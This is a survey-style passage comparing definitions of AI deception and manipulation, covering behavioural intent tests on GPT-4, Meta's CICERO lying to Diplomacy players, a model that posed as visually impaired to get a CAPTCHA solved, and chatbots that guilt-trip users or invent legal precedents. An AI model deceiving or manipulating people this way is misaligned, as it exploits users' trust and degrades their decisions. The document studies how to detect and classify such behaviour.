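"Belief" has a thin meaning here. S has just observed its own strength, but by this definition it has no belief about it, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. The definition of deception also leaves out manipulation that involves no false belief, but the test for intention applies more widely. An evaluator could tell the lonely chatbot that the user has already decided to stay for another hour. If the chatbot then stops appealing to guilt, that is evidence that it was using guilt to keep the user there.

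Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition to train agents that do not deceive. One method removed the causal link between S's decision and T's, so that S had nothing to gain from influencing T. This worked in the war game, but in another game S could gain only by influencing T's guess at a number, and the agent learned nothing. Another method, called shielding, checked each candidate policy against the definition and rejected only the deceptive ones. It found the best honest policy in both games. These are toy problems in which a program can check every possible situation, but they illustrate a practical reason to include intent. A developer who can distinguish deception from other influence does not have to stop an assistant from teaching people things.

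### Applying the test to GPT-4

In 2024 Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the model a scenario, then changed the prompt so that a particular outcome had already happened and checked whether its reply changed meaningfully. When they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

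This evidence is fairly easy to gather, because the evaluator only needs to rerun the model under changed conditions. It can also mislead, because changing the prompt to fix one outcome can easily change something else as well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations besides the naive one, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

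They prove that an agent's behaviour reveals its intention, as defined by its own beliefs and goals, if the agent always finds the best policy when conditions change and changes its policy only when it has something to gain. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption. They also criticise Carroll and colleagues for writing that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" without making clear what that means. The inequality is more precise than that phrase, but the evaluator still has to decide which outcomes to fix.

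### Deception as role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that a dialogue agent literally has intentions. It continues a text in the way its training data makes likely, and so plays whatever character the conversation has set up. That character may be a liar. They use this to separate three ways in which an agent can state a falsehood:

- It can make something up, which they say comes naturally to a model without further training.
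- It can be wrong "in good faith", when it plays a truthful character but has incorrect information encoded in it. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final might name France as the champions.
- It can deceive "deliberately", when it plays a deceptive character.

With enough outputs, an evaluator can tell from them alone whether an AI agent is making things up, making a good-faith error, or lying deliberately. If the same question produces a different answer each time, the agent is making things up. A good-faith error stays much the same. A deliberate lie may also be stable within one conversation, but it should change with what the listener knows. In one example, someone prompts a model to overcharge for a car. One buyer knows the mileage but not the age, and another knows the age but not the mileage. To deceive both, the model has to lie to the first about the age and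 to the second about the mileage, so an evaluator who plays both buyers can expose it.

Like the test for intention, this test looks for behaviour that changes with the situation to serve an aim. Shanahan and colleagues attribute that aim to the character, not to the model. Their account is mainly about base models, which have had no further training from human feedback, and they say it is unclear how such training affects their account. Most public chatbots have had this training, and a model that has learned to sound consistent could perhaps repeat a fabrication as consistently as an honest mistake. Attributing the aim to the character also doesn't reduce the harm, because a user who sends money to a swindling chatbot still loses it.

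### Definitions without intent

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, accept the same point about harm and conclude that a definition should not wait for a theory of AI minds. They define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on AI systems having beliefs or goals, but an appendix argues that AI systems of the time may well have both, on the functionalist view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. They also argue that even if the role-play account is correct, AI systems can learn to adopt deceptive roles, so people still need to watch for deception.

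"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" (2023) uses CICERO as its main example. Meta built CICERO to play the board game Diplomacy and tried to train it to be honest. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. In another game, after a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

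An evaluator applying this definition needs enough transcripts to show a pattern, and a plausible account of what the system was optimising for. CICERO was optimising for winning, which is clear from the rules of the game. The goal is less obvious for a general assistant, and Park and colleagues allow a very wide range of outcomes, including pleasing users and imitating human text. They therefore say a language model is deceptive when it repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. Shanahan and colleagues would probably call that an error in good faith. Under the behavioural test for intention, the model probably would not count as intending to deceive either, because it would presumably give the same answer to a user who already believed it.

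Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, go further and define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They note that human persuasion usually requires intent, but they leave intent out of their definition because, when a system causes a change that no designer wanted, it is hard to know whether to attribute that change to the system's own "intent". Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended.

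Under this definition, an evaluator can test for persuasion without examining the model, by measuring what users believe before and after a conversation, preferably against a comparison group. But a correct weather forecast persuades in the same sense as LaMDA did, so the evaluator needs another criterion to decide whether the influence was manipulative.

Later definitions have recombined these parts. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same short title as the one by Park and colleagues, defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure "self-beneficial outcomes", which brings back the benefit condition of Kenton and colleagues. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effect by changes in belief. Researchers can give a model a hidden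 objective in an experiment, but to apply this definition to a commercial assistant, they would first have to find out whether it had one.

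## Defining manipulative outputs by their mechanism, 2024

An evaluator can judge a system's text by how it is likely to influence a reader, without determining the system's objective. El-Sayed and colleagues based their April 2024 taxonomy on a definition of this kind. It classifies "generative AI outputs", which in practice means messages, rather than the system that wrote them or the company that runs it.

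### The three conditions

An output is manipulative under this definition if it meets three conditions:

1. The system presents it to users in a way that is likely to make them form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It works "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information".
3. Its way of doing so will probably undermine or "degrade the cognitive autonomy, quality, and/or integrity" of the user's decisions.

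A heuristic is a shortcut for making decisions, such as choosing the busier of two restaurants. Relying on such shortcuts can lead to cognitive biases.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a broadband company's website to cancel her contract. It replies that most people who leave regret it within a month, although nobody has collected figures on this. The reply is likely to make her hesitate. It meets all three conditions because it plays on the mental shortcut of doing what other people do, misrepresents what the company knows, and draws her attention away from the price.

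If the assistant had correctly told her about a cancellation fee, it might have kept her just as effectively. El-Sayed and colleagues would call that rational persuasion. Their definition of rationally persuasive outputs shares the condition about likely influence with their definition of manipulative ones, but also requires relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A message's effectiveness therefore doesn't affect whether it counts as manipulation or rational persuasion.

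The reply was manipulative even if the customer sees through the claim about regret and cancels anyway, because the 2024 definition depends only on the reply's likely effect on her choice and her reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' 2021 definition required that the human respond and that the response benefit the agent. The 2024 definition drops both requirements, so a tester doesn't need to know what the customer did next or what the model's training rewarded.

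### The missing intent

The tester doesn't need to know what anyone intended either, even though El-Sayed and colleagues first quote a definition that requires intent. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, manipulation means "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities (Daniel Susser is also one of the paper's twenty authors). The paper's own definition leaves out intention, covertness and targeting, and keeps only the exploiting. The paper also mentions the sender's intent when discussing rational persuasion, but leaves it out of the definition.

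The paper doesn't explain why it dropped intent. One likely reason is concern about influence nobody had planned. It says that companies are releasing models that generate persuasive content "whether by design or not", and cites the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. An intent-based definition could exclude such a case. Two of its authors, Zachary Kenton and Tom Everitt, had also argued in 2021 that testers could identify deception without attributing intent to a machine. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a survey published later in 2024, explains a similar choice by saying that phrases such as "the model intends to deceive the user" could mislead readers. Its definition of manipulation also omits intent, though it keeps covertness.

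El-Sayed and colleagues say slightly more about covertness. Their definition doesn't mention it, but in a footnote they acknowledge Klenk's counterexamples and add that covertness is still considered important in many accounts.

*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adopts the division between rational persuasion and manipulation, but it mistakenly gives the sentence quoted from Susser as the definition of manipulation. A test based on that summary would require influence to be intentional and hidden, which the 2024 definition does not.

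The condition about decision-making appears almost word for word in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report published in the same month. Eight of the ten people who wrote its chapter on influence also worked on the taxonomy. According to the chapter, developers may intend an assistant's manipulation, but it may also result from a badly specified training objective, personalisation that builds trust, or a design meant to keep users engaged. In the chapter's example, a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement tells a user to keep working out to be "date ready", and the user ends up injured.

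The chapter uses a "non-moralised" definition of manipulation, under which calling an influence manipulative doesn't automatically count against it, and considers the ethics separately. El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as wrong in itself. The difference is small in practice, because the chapter also concludes that manipulation of this sort fails to respect the user's autonomy.

### Process harm and outcome harm

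If manipulation is wrong in itself, a manipulative message causes process harm to its recipient even if they then make a good decision. Outcome harm depends on what the recipient comes to believe or do. A table by El-Sayed and colleagues, slightly reworded here, shows how both kinds of harm relate to each form of persuasion.

| Type of harm | Rational persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Process harm | No, if the audience can follow the reasons | Yes, to autonomy or cognitive integrity |
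| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible |

Rational persuasion can lead to serious harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder. In another, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Both examples involve outcome harm without process harm, because the reasoning was sound as far as it went.

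The qualification about the audience comes from a note to the table. According to the note, presenting good arguments in a language or technical vocabulary that the listener doesn't understand is not rational persuasion and verges on manipulation in disguise. The same explanation from a mortgage adviser could therefore be rational persuasion for an accountant but verge on manipulation for a first-time buyer who doesn't understand its terms.

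The "yes" in the table follows almost automatically from the definition, since an output counts as manipulative only if it is likely to damage someone's decision-making. But the likely damage may not occur. The broadband customer who laughs at the claim about regret has received a manipulative message, yet her reasoning seems unimpaired. She suffered process harm only if the attempt itself wronged her, whatever its effect on her thinking. El-Sayed and colleagues don't discuss this case.

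An appendix to the paper also treats autonomy as an outcome, listing it among eight types of harm: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. The example of autonomy harm is a user who comes to rely on an AI system for decisions about jobs and partners, and gradually loses the skill or inclination to make them alone. This dependence affects many later decisions, whereas a single guilt trip can interfere with one. A tester could look for a guilt trip in a transcript but would need to follow the user for months to establish dependence.

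### Five reasons to focus on process

El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for concentrating on process harm. Most of these reasons are also relevant to the wording of their definition, though they aren't presented as arguments for it.

*Tractability* most clearly favours a definition that applies to outputs and requires only a likely effect. Many things affect what a person does, so it is difficult to show that a chatbot caused a particular outcome. Suppose a user of a mental health chatbot leaves her job. The chatbot may have encouraged her to avoid crowded places, but she may also have had a bad manager and a long commute. A developer can examine the chatbot's replies before release without having to separate such causes.

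The *consensus* argument for defining manipulation by technique is that people agree more readily about the harm in manipulative processes than about many harmful outcomes. Persuading users to count calories, for example, may help one reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. If the definition is based on technique, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which outcomes are bad. People probably agree widely that gaslighting, or making someone doubt their own sense of reality, is harmful. They agree much less about flattery or emotional appeals, and philosophers still dispute whether manipulation is always wrong. The agreement may therefore cover only the worst techniques.

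The *nature of the interaction* matters because a chatbot can adjust its approach as the user replies, and can influence someone in small steps over a long period. If each step changes the user's opinion only slightly, an evaluator who measures opinions after one conversation may find nothing. Examining the technique could reveal the problem sooner. But this reason also counts against a definition that applies to single outputs. If a companion chatbot agrees once a week for a year that the user's sister sounds selfish, no single message is remarkable, and any manipulation lies in the series of messages.

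*Double impact* means that reducing process harm should also reduce outcome harm. Someone whose reasoning has been disrupted is less able to make a well-informed choice, and so more likely to make one that is bad for them. This would make the condition about decision-making useful as an early warning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later tested the link between the two harms, which is an empirical claim, in experiments with people.

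*Neglectedness* is the least relevant to the definition. Technology companies had focused on outcomes, for example by prohibiting content that encourages self-harm, so work on process would fill a gap. That is a good reason to study manipulative techniques, but it doesn't help decide which techniques are manipulative.

### The six mechanisms

To make the definition usable, El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms of AI persuasion and the model features that contribute to each. They chose the mechanisms through a literature review and workshops with academics in fields including philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics. They describe the list as a starting point and rank the mechanisms by risk of process harm.

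| Mechanism | Some contributing features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human; fake expertise; unlabelled synthetic voices or images | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering; gaslighting; social conformity pressure | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I"; using a human name; simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery; mirroring the user; agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
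| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring on a first figure; setting defaults; cherry-picking facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user; adapting to the user's views or psychological profile | Lower |

The paper uses "mechanism" in two senses. A footnote defines mechanisms as psychological processes, which take place in the person, but the term later covers the functions and attributes that enable a model to persuade. The user's tendency to agree with people they like is a mechanism in the first sense, and the model's flattery is one in the second. The definition of manipulation depends on the link between the two, because flattery matters only if it affects how the user decides.

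El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception highest because they hold that it always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. They mention a model that got someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs off websites, by pretending to be a person with impaired vision. The helper may have reasoned well, but from a false belief.

Manipulative strategies include exaggerating dangers, blaming one group unfairly for a problem, and making threats. The paper cites research in which appeals to guilt increased compliance. It replaces "peer pressure" with "social conformity pressure" because an AI system can't belong to anyone's group of friends. A model might still tell a user that her friends, or most of society, would disapprove of her choice.

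Rapport, anthropomorphism and the choice environment can each support honest persuasion as well as manipulation. People listen more readily to someone they trust, whether the argument is good or bad. El-Sayed and colleagues still see some inherent risk in rapport, because a chatbot that expresses affection suggests feelings that, in their view, it can't have. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human, does harm to the extent that it makes users think they are talking to a person. But an assistant with a human face can still give them accurate facts about train travel. Every reply shapes the choice environment, because it has to put something first. The arrangement becomes manipulative when, for example, it uses a bias to hide or distract from the most relevant information.

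Personalisation comes last because rational arguments can be personalised too. A system designed to persuade people to take the train can tell a busy traveller that the train is faster than driving and an environmentally minded one that it produces less carbon. Neither argument interferes with the traveller's reasoning. The outcome can still be bad, for example if the busy traveller decides to take a private jet. Personalisation can also make other mechanisms more effective, for example by targeting fearmongering at someone prone to anxiety.

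El-Sayed and colleagues rank the mechanisms by how likely each is to cause process harm, which they think they can judge without knowing the context. Gaslighting ranks high because it reduces autonomy whoever the user is, and because people who doubt their own perceptions are more likely to make bad decisions. They intend the ranking only as a guide to which countermeasures to develop first, say it is "not an exact science", and invite people to contest it.

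El-Sayed and colleagues argue that generative AI creates a new kind of risk partly because a system can adapt its strategy to a user in real time. This adaptation is a large part of what they call personalisation, which they rank as the least harmful mechanism. Both claims can be true if personalisation is harmless alone and dangerous in combination with other mechanisms. But a developer who addressed the mechanisms from most to least harmful might leave personalisation until last, even though it is the feature that most distinguishes a chatbot from printed text.

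### Definitions that a classifier can use

The countermeasures explain much of the definition's form. A classifier is a program that assigns text to categories, such as "fearmongering" or "not fearmongering". To build one, developers typically collect examples, have people label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The classifier receives only text, perhaps including some of the preceding conversation. It can't use the author's intentions if nobody knows them, or the message's effect on a user who hasn't read it yet.

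El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google unit whose Perspective API scores comments for toxicity, had built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Developers could use these to filter a model's replies, or to penalise manipulative ones during training. They also discuss giving a language model the definition and the list of mechanisms and asking it to classify the replies. This requires few or no labelled examples, but people can evade classifiers of this kind fairly easily.

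Red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix it, have a similar need. If a developer asks them to elicit gaslighting, they have to recognise it, and their colleagues have to agree that they found it. An instruction to make the model manipulate someone is much harder to follow if manipulation requires that somebody actually change their mind.

A written list of techniques may also correct for a weakness in human feedback. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that raters may not notice manipulation that works unconsciously. Raters may even reward it, since people tend to enjoy agreement. A rater told to look for flattery has at least some chance of catching it.

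Manipulation can be hard to label consistently. For *MentalManip* (2024), a dataset of conversations, three of 17 student annotators judged whether each dialogue contained manipulation. Their agreement was 0.596, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper describes this as moderate, and says no better was expected because the judgement is "very subjective". For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), another dataset, annotators labelled eleven techniques. They found evasion and feigned innocence fairly clear, but intimidation was hard to identify and sometimes hard to tell from rationalisation. They also warned that people who see too few ordinary conversations start finding manipulation everywhere.

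These results concern conversations between people, and a narrower task may be easier. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 chatbot replies to users saying goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for tactics such as implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues likewise reduced the 2024 list to eight manipulative cues, then used a language model to search transcripts for them.

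### Problems in applying the definition

The definition doesn't mention intent, but El-Sayed and colleagues bring it in when they explain the mechanisms. They write that the "primary objective" of manipulative strategies is to bypass rational decision-making and erode cognitive autonomy. A strategy can't have an objective, so the objective has to belong to whoever uses it. Taken literally, the sentence would exclude most manipulators. A broadband company that makes customers feel guilty about leaving wants their money and probably has no interest in their cognitive autonomy. The sentence makes better sense as a claim that manipulative strategies work by getting around a person's reasoning, which fits the definition and doesn't require intent.

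Later work has brought intent back more deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2024 taxonomy, say they base their definition on it but describe manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in multi-turn conversations, sorts manipulation by mechanism, but one of its three main categories involves "covert strategic intentions".

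Threats are also hard to place. El-Sayed and colleagues describe coercion in language as the use of forceful and threatening tactics, and distinguish it from manipulation partly because coercion is overt and manipulation covert. But they also list threats among the manipulative strategies, such as a chatbot's threat to end the conversation unless the user complies, and a threat can't work if the user doesn't notice it. Their definition of manipulation doesn't require covertness, so it can include threats, but the contrast with coercion then needs another basis. The most plausible one is whether the user can resist, which is already part of their definition of persuasion.

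The paper defines deception in several ways. In one place it means instilling false beliefs, and in another the paper quotes Park and colleagues' definition. The main discussion of mechanisms defines it as "successfully" claiming that false things are true or true things false, while the appendix drops "successfully". A footnote calls all this a simplification and mentions Shanahan and colleagues' narrower account, which limits deception to deliberate falsehoods.

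The definitions classify differently a case that El-Sayed and colleagues mention, in which a chatbot invented legal precedents and a lawyer relied on them. If deception means instilling a false belief, the chatbot deceived him. If he had checked the precedents and found that they did not exist, only the version in the appendix would count this as deception. Park and colleagues' wording would require a pattern and some outcome that the chatbot was pursuing. For Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot that was merely making things up did not deceive anyone.

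El-Sayed and colleagues write that this chatbot "manipulated" the lawyer. The output fits their definition because it misrepresented information and was likely to damage his decisions. By the same reasoning, any confident mistake that affects a choice is manipulative, including a wrong train time. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by requiring a benefit to the agent. The 2024 definition requires neither intent nor benefit, so it offers no obvious way to separate manipulation from error. A tester who applied it literally would rate the least accurate models among the most manipulative.

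### Politeness, framing and other everyday influence

Using the exploitation of biases and heuristics as a criterion raises the opposite difficulty, because much harmless conversation works through shortcuts. People warm to an assistant that says "please" and pay more attention to whatever it mentions first. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, made this objection to definitions based on bypassing reason, though his article predates the taxonomy by two months and so doesn't discuss it. He points out that people often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, and that this is usually neither irrational nor the result of manipulation. Trusting a familiar name can also be rational when recognition goes with quality.

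El-Sayed and colleagues accept much of this. They cite research suggesting that intuition and simple heuristics sometimes lead to better decisions than long analysis, and they argue that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. They also say that any conversation has to arrange information somehow. They answer with the condition about decision-making, under which politeness that makes a conversation pleasant isn't manipulative, even if it influences the user, because it leaves her judgement intact.

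This answer works for easy cases but depends heavily on "degrade", which the paper gives no test for. Suppose a patient asks a health assistant about an operation, and it tells her that 90% of patients survive. Research on framing suggests that she may react differently than if she had heard that 10% die, though both statements are accurate. The assistant could reduce the problem by giving both figures, but one would still have to come first. If it gives only the survival rate, it is unclear whether it has degraded her decision or simply answered her question.

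Many of the listed features have a standard built into their definitions. Fearmongering means exaggerating or fabricating dangers, scapegoating means blaming people unfairly, and guarantees count only if they are unsubstantiated. An accurate warning about a gas leak is therefore not fearmongering, even if it is frightening. However, a tester often can't apply these standards from the text alone. The broadband assistant's claim about regret would be relevant evidence if the company had a sound survey behind it, but the transcript would be the same with or without the survey.

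### Likely for whom?

The definition uses "likely" twice without specifying whom the likelihood applies to. A message that says "everyone your age has already done this" may have little effect on a confident adult but a strong effect on a lonely teenager. A tester could reach different verdicts depending on whether they imagine an average user, the most vulnerable user the product is meant for, or the actual person in the transcript.

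In an appendix, El-Sayed and colleagues list factors that can make someone more susceptible, including age, mental health, loneliness, knowledge of the subject, social deprivation and timing. They suggest, for example, that a person who isn't a native speaker may be especially vulnerable to fake expertise. Their note about unintelligible arguments also means that the same text can be rational persuasion for one reader and not for another. But they rank the mechanisms on the assumption that process harm doesn't depend on context. They could reconcile these positions by saying that context changes how much harm a mechanism does but not whether it does any. That is plausible for gaslighting, but less so for a first price that anchors an inexperienced buyer and has no effect on a dealer.

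One way to settle this is to use Susser and colleagues' concept of manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A developer could ask what someone with reasonable knowledge of the product's users should expect a message to do. An assistant for schoolchildren would then have to meet a stricter standard than one for bond traders. The 2024 paper doesn't adopt such a standard, so each team that uses the definition has to choose its own.

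### Looking beyond the text

Klenk's most serious objection is to judging manipulation from text at all. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and he thinks nobody can reliably tell which without knowing why the speaker said it. A classifier would have to account for many contextual factors, some of them unknown.

He proposes indifference as the criterion instead. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This doesn't require an intention to trick anyone. A shop owner might let software test page designs and keep whichever sells most. If the winning design pressures customers, the owner has manipulated them by not caring how the sales came about. One can also apply the criterion to a system without intentions by asking what function a particular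 message serves.

The same true statement can count as manipulation under one definition but not the other. Suppose the broadband company does have a sound survey showing that most departing customers regret leaving, and its assistant mentions the survey only because it learned in training that doing so prevents cancellations. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call the message rational persuasion, since it offers relevant evidence. Klenk would call it manipulation, because the assistant would have said anything else that prevented cancellations equally well.

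The indifference criterion has its own difficulty with harmless influence. Klenk uses dressing up for a job interview as an example of influence that doesn't look like manipulation. Yet applicants usually wear suits to make a good impression, not to give the interviewer reasons, so the criterion may count this as manipulation unless the suit is evidence that they take the job seriously. Applying the criterion also requires knowing why a system produced a message. The company that trained the assistant may know this, but an outside tester with a transcript generally won't.

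Klenk also worries about definitions that combine several criteria, as Kenton and colleagues' did, because different forms of manipulation need different remedies. Telling users how an assistant is trying to influence them might counter hidden influence, but it would do little against open pressure. This objection applies less to the 2024 taxonomy than its broad definition suggests, because the taxonomy also lists specific mechanisms. A developer can use that list to build one classifier for fearmongering and another for scapegoating, and can make a chatbot that claims to be human disclose that it is an AI system.

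## The definitions applied to the same six cases

Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each brings some kinds of influence into view and leaves others in the dark. Applying four definitions to the same six cases makes the gaps easier to see:

- Scam email: a swindler has an assistant write a personalised email, apparently from a relative, to get someone's bank details.
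- Withheld risks: a fitness assistant keeps quiet about the dangers of over-exercise. Its developers trained it to keep people using it, but nobody planned the silence.
- Invented fact: an assistant makes up a medical fact, and the user believes it.
- Failed fear appeal: an assistant tries to frighten a user into doing something, and she ignores it.
- Diet advice: an assistant gives a user accurate arguments for eating more healthily, and he develops an eating disorder.
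- Requested guilt: a user asks a coaching assistant to make him feel guilty whenever he strays from his training plan.

The scam email comes from the 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, the withheld risks from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (the "assistants report" below), and the diet advice from El-Sayed and colleagues, who give the mechanism-based definition. The intent-based definition by Susser and colleagues is a baseline.

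The 2021 taxonomy does not define manipulation, so applying it to the cases means using three related concepts: malicious use, in which someone intends harm; deception, in which the model causes a false belief; and hazardous nudging, which is opaque to the user, unintended or harmful. The assistants report and the mechanism-based definition both require misrepresented information or exploited biases that are likely to damage a person's decision-making. The intent-based definition requires that someone intentionally and covertly influence a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the target decides.

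Each cell shows whether the case counts as manipulation under the definition. If the definition's wording or the facts of the case leave that unclear, the cell gives the question whose answer would settle it.

| Case | 2021 taxonomy | Assistants report | Mechanism-based definition | Intent-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the victim falls for it |
| Withheld risks | Open: is a hazardous nudge manipulation? | Yes | Open: were its messages one-sided? | No |
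| Invented fact | Open: is deception manipulation? | Open: did the invention serve an objective? | Yes, read literally | No |
| Failed fear appeal | Open: did a person mean harm by it? | Open: did it exaggerate the danger? | Open: did it exaggerate the danger? | No, at most an attempt |
| Diet advice | No | No | No | No |
| Requested guilt | No, unless it does harm | Open: does the guilt impair his decisions? | Open: does the guilt impair his decisions? | No, while he recognises it |

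### The clauses behind the verdicts

The diet advice is not manipulation under any of the four definitions, because the assistant gave accurate reasons that the user could follow. None of the texts treats the result as harmless. Weidinger and colleagues observe that true information does not always benefit the person who receives it, and the assistants report accepts that rational persuasion can be impermissible because of the harm it does, even when it respects a person's autonomy. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the advice would become manipulation if someone had hidden a purpose behind the arguments. For example, if a maker of diet pills had secretly arranged for the assistant to raise the subject, the user would have been acting on the company's plan without knowing it. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the arguments would still be rational persuasion.

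The scam email is nearly as easy to classify, since the swindler supplies the intention, the secrecy and the false information. But the mechanism-based definition covers only outputs that reach "users", and the victim isn't using the assistant. El-Sayed and colleagues' statement of scope does cover the email, because it includes text that one person can send to another word for word. It excludes general information about how to persuade people. So if the swindler had asked only for tips on sounding trustworthy and then written the email himself, the assistant's answer would be out of scope, though the victim might lose just as much money. Under the intent-based definition, the swindler has manipulated the victim only if she doesn't see what he is doing, so if she recognises the scam and deletes the email, he has only attempted to manipulate her.

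The definitions disagree about the withheld risks because they treat intent differently. For Susser and colleagues, an influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. The fitness assistant's silence probably meets that standard, but they don't count it as manipulation because nobody hid the risks on purpose. The assistants report does count it, because its definition includes manipulation produced by a badly specified training objective.

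El-Sayed and colleagues don't require intent either, but they classify outputs. Their list of model features includes cherry-picking, which covers leaving out relevant information. If the user asked whether she should train every day and the assistant listed only the benefits, that reply would count as cherry-picking. If the subject never came up, a tester would have no output to classify.

Weidinger and colleagues recognise the danger when they note that omitting critical information can lead to a harmful false belief, and again when they list lack of intent as one of the things that can make a nudge hazardous. Neither passage is enough to determine whether the assistant manipulated anyone, and more facts about the assistant wouldn't help, because the taxonomy doesn't separate manipulation from related concepts. Klenk made a similar complaint about the 2022 version, writing that it doesn't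 adequately distinguish manipulation from deception, so a designer can't tell whether preventing deception would be enough.

That gap also affects the case of the invented fact. Weidinger and colleagues would class it as deception, which may or may not make it manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues would have to call it manipulation, because their wording, read literally, doesn't exclude errors. Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, because nobody meant to mislead the user.

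The assistants report is harder to apply here because it describes manipulation as a kind of "influencing strategy", and a random error hardly counts as a strategy. But it also warns that an assistant whose objective is to satisfy people may make itself look more helpful than it is. If the developers investigated and found that training had rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance, then the invention served an objective, and the case for calling it manipulation would be stronger.

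The definitions treat the failed fear appeal differently because they disagree on whether manipulation has to succeed. Susser and colleagues would call it attempted manipulation at most, and only if whoever was behind the message had tried to conceal the strategy. The two definitions from 2024 require only a likely effect, so the result depends on whether the assistant exaggerated the danger, even though the user was indifferent.

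Whether the 2021 taxonomy covers a failed appeal seems to depend on whether a person intended harm. Its examples of malicious use show a model complying with a harmful request and end before any victim responds, so a swindler's failed threat would presumably still count. If no person intended harm, the nearest entry is the one on nudging, and the fuller of its two definitions requires a change in behaviour. This difference is probably an accident of drafting.

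### Guilt by request

The coaching assistant is the hardest case because the user asked to be guilt-tripped. Susser and colleagues suspect that most apparent examples of open guilt-tripping are failed attempts at covert guilt-tripping. That explanation doesn't fit a coach who never tried to hide anything, but their definition still doesn't count the coaching as manipulation, because a person who knows about an influence can take it into account. The person has to know about it at the time, however. A user who made the request in January and has forgotten it by March may feel guilty without remembering why the assistant is so stern.

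Whether the case counts as manipulation also depends on what the definition says must be hidden. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and then tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. A user who asked an assistant to make him feel guilty about missed runs would know why and how it was influencing him, but he might not know that it was reading his takeaway orders.

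El-Sayed and colleagues include appeals to guilt among the manipulative strategies, which they rank as high-risk whatever the context, but they also acknowledge that people willingly seek out persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. The classification of this case therefore depends on their condition about decision-making, and it could change from day to day. On a rainy evening, guilt may help the user do what he had already decided to do, but when his knee hurts, the same message may stop him from thinking clearly about whether to rest.

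The assistants report is equally uncertain about the label but clearer about what the assistant may do. It considers it plausible that assistants may use some forms of pre-commitment and strategic prompting to help people reach long-term fitness or financial goals. The report doesn't define manipulation as wrong, so it can call the guilt manipulative and still permit it. Under Weidinger and colleagues' definition, the nudge is neither opaque nor unintended, so only harm could make it hazardous. More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* has described manipulation in general as exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgement, often but not always covertly, so the user's consent to the guilt wouldn't rule out manipulation.

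### What each definition requires

The verdicts follow from a small number of requirements.

| Definition | Intent, and whose | Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 taxonomy | A user's or developer's, for malicious use only | None | Actual, for deception and nudging |
| Assistants report | None | Misrepresentation or exploited biases | Likely |
| Mechanism-based definition | None | Misrepresentation or exploited biases | Likely |
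| Intent-based definition | The manipulator's | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness in decision-making | Actual |

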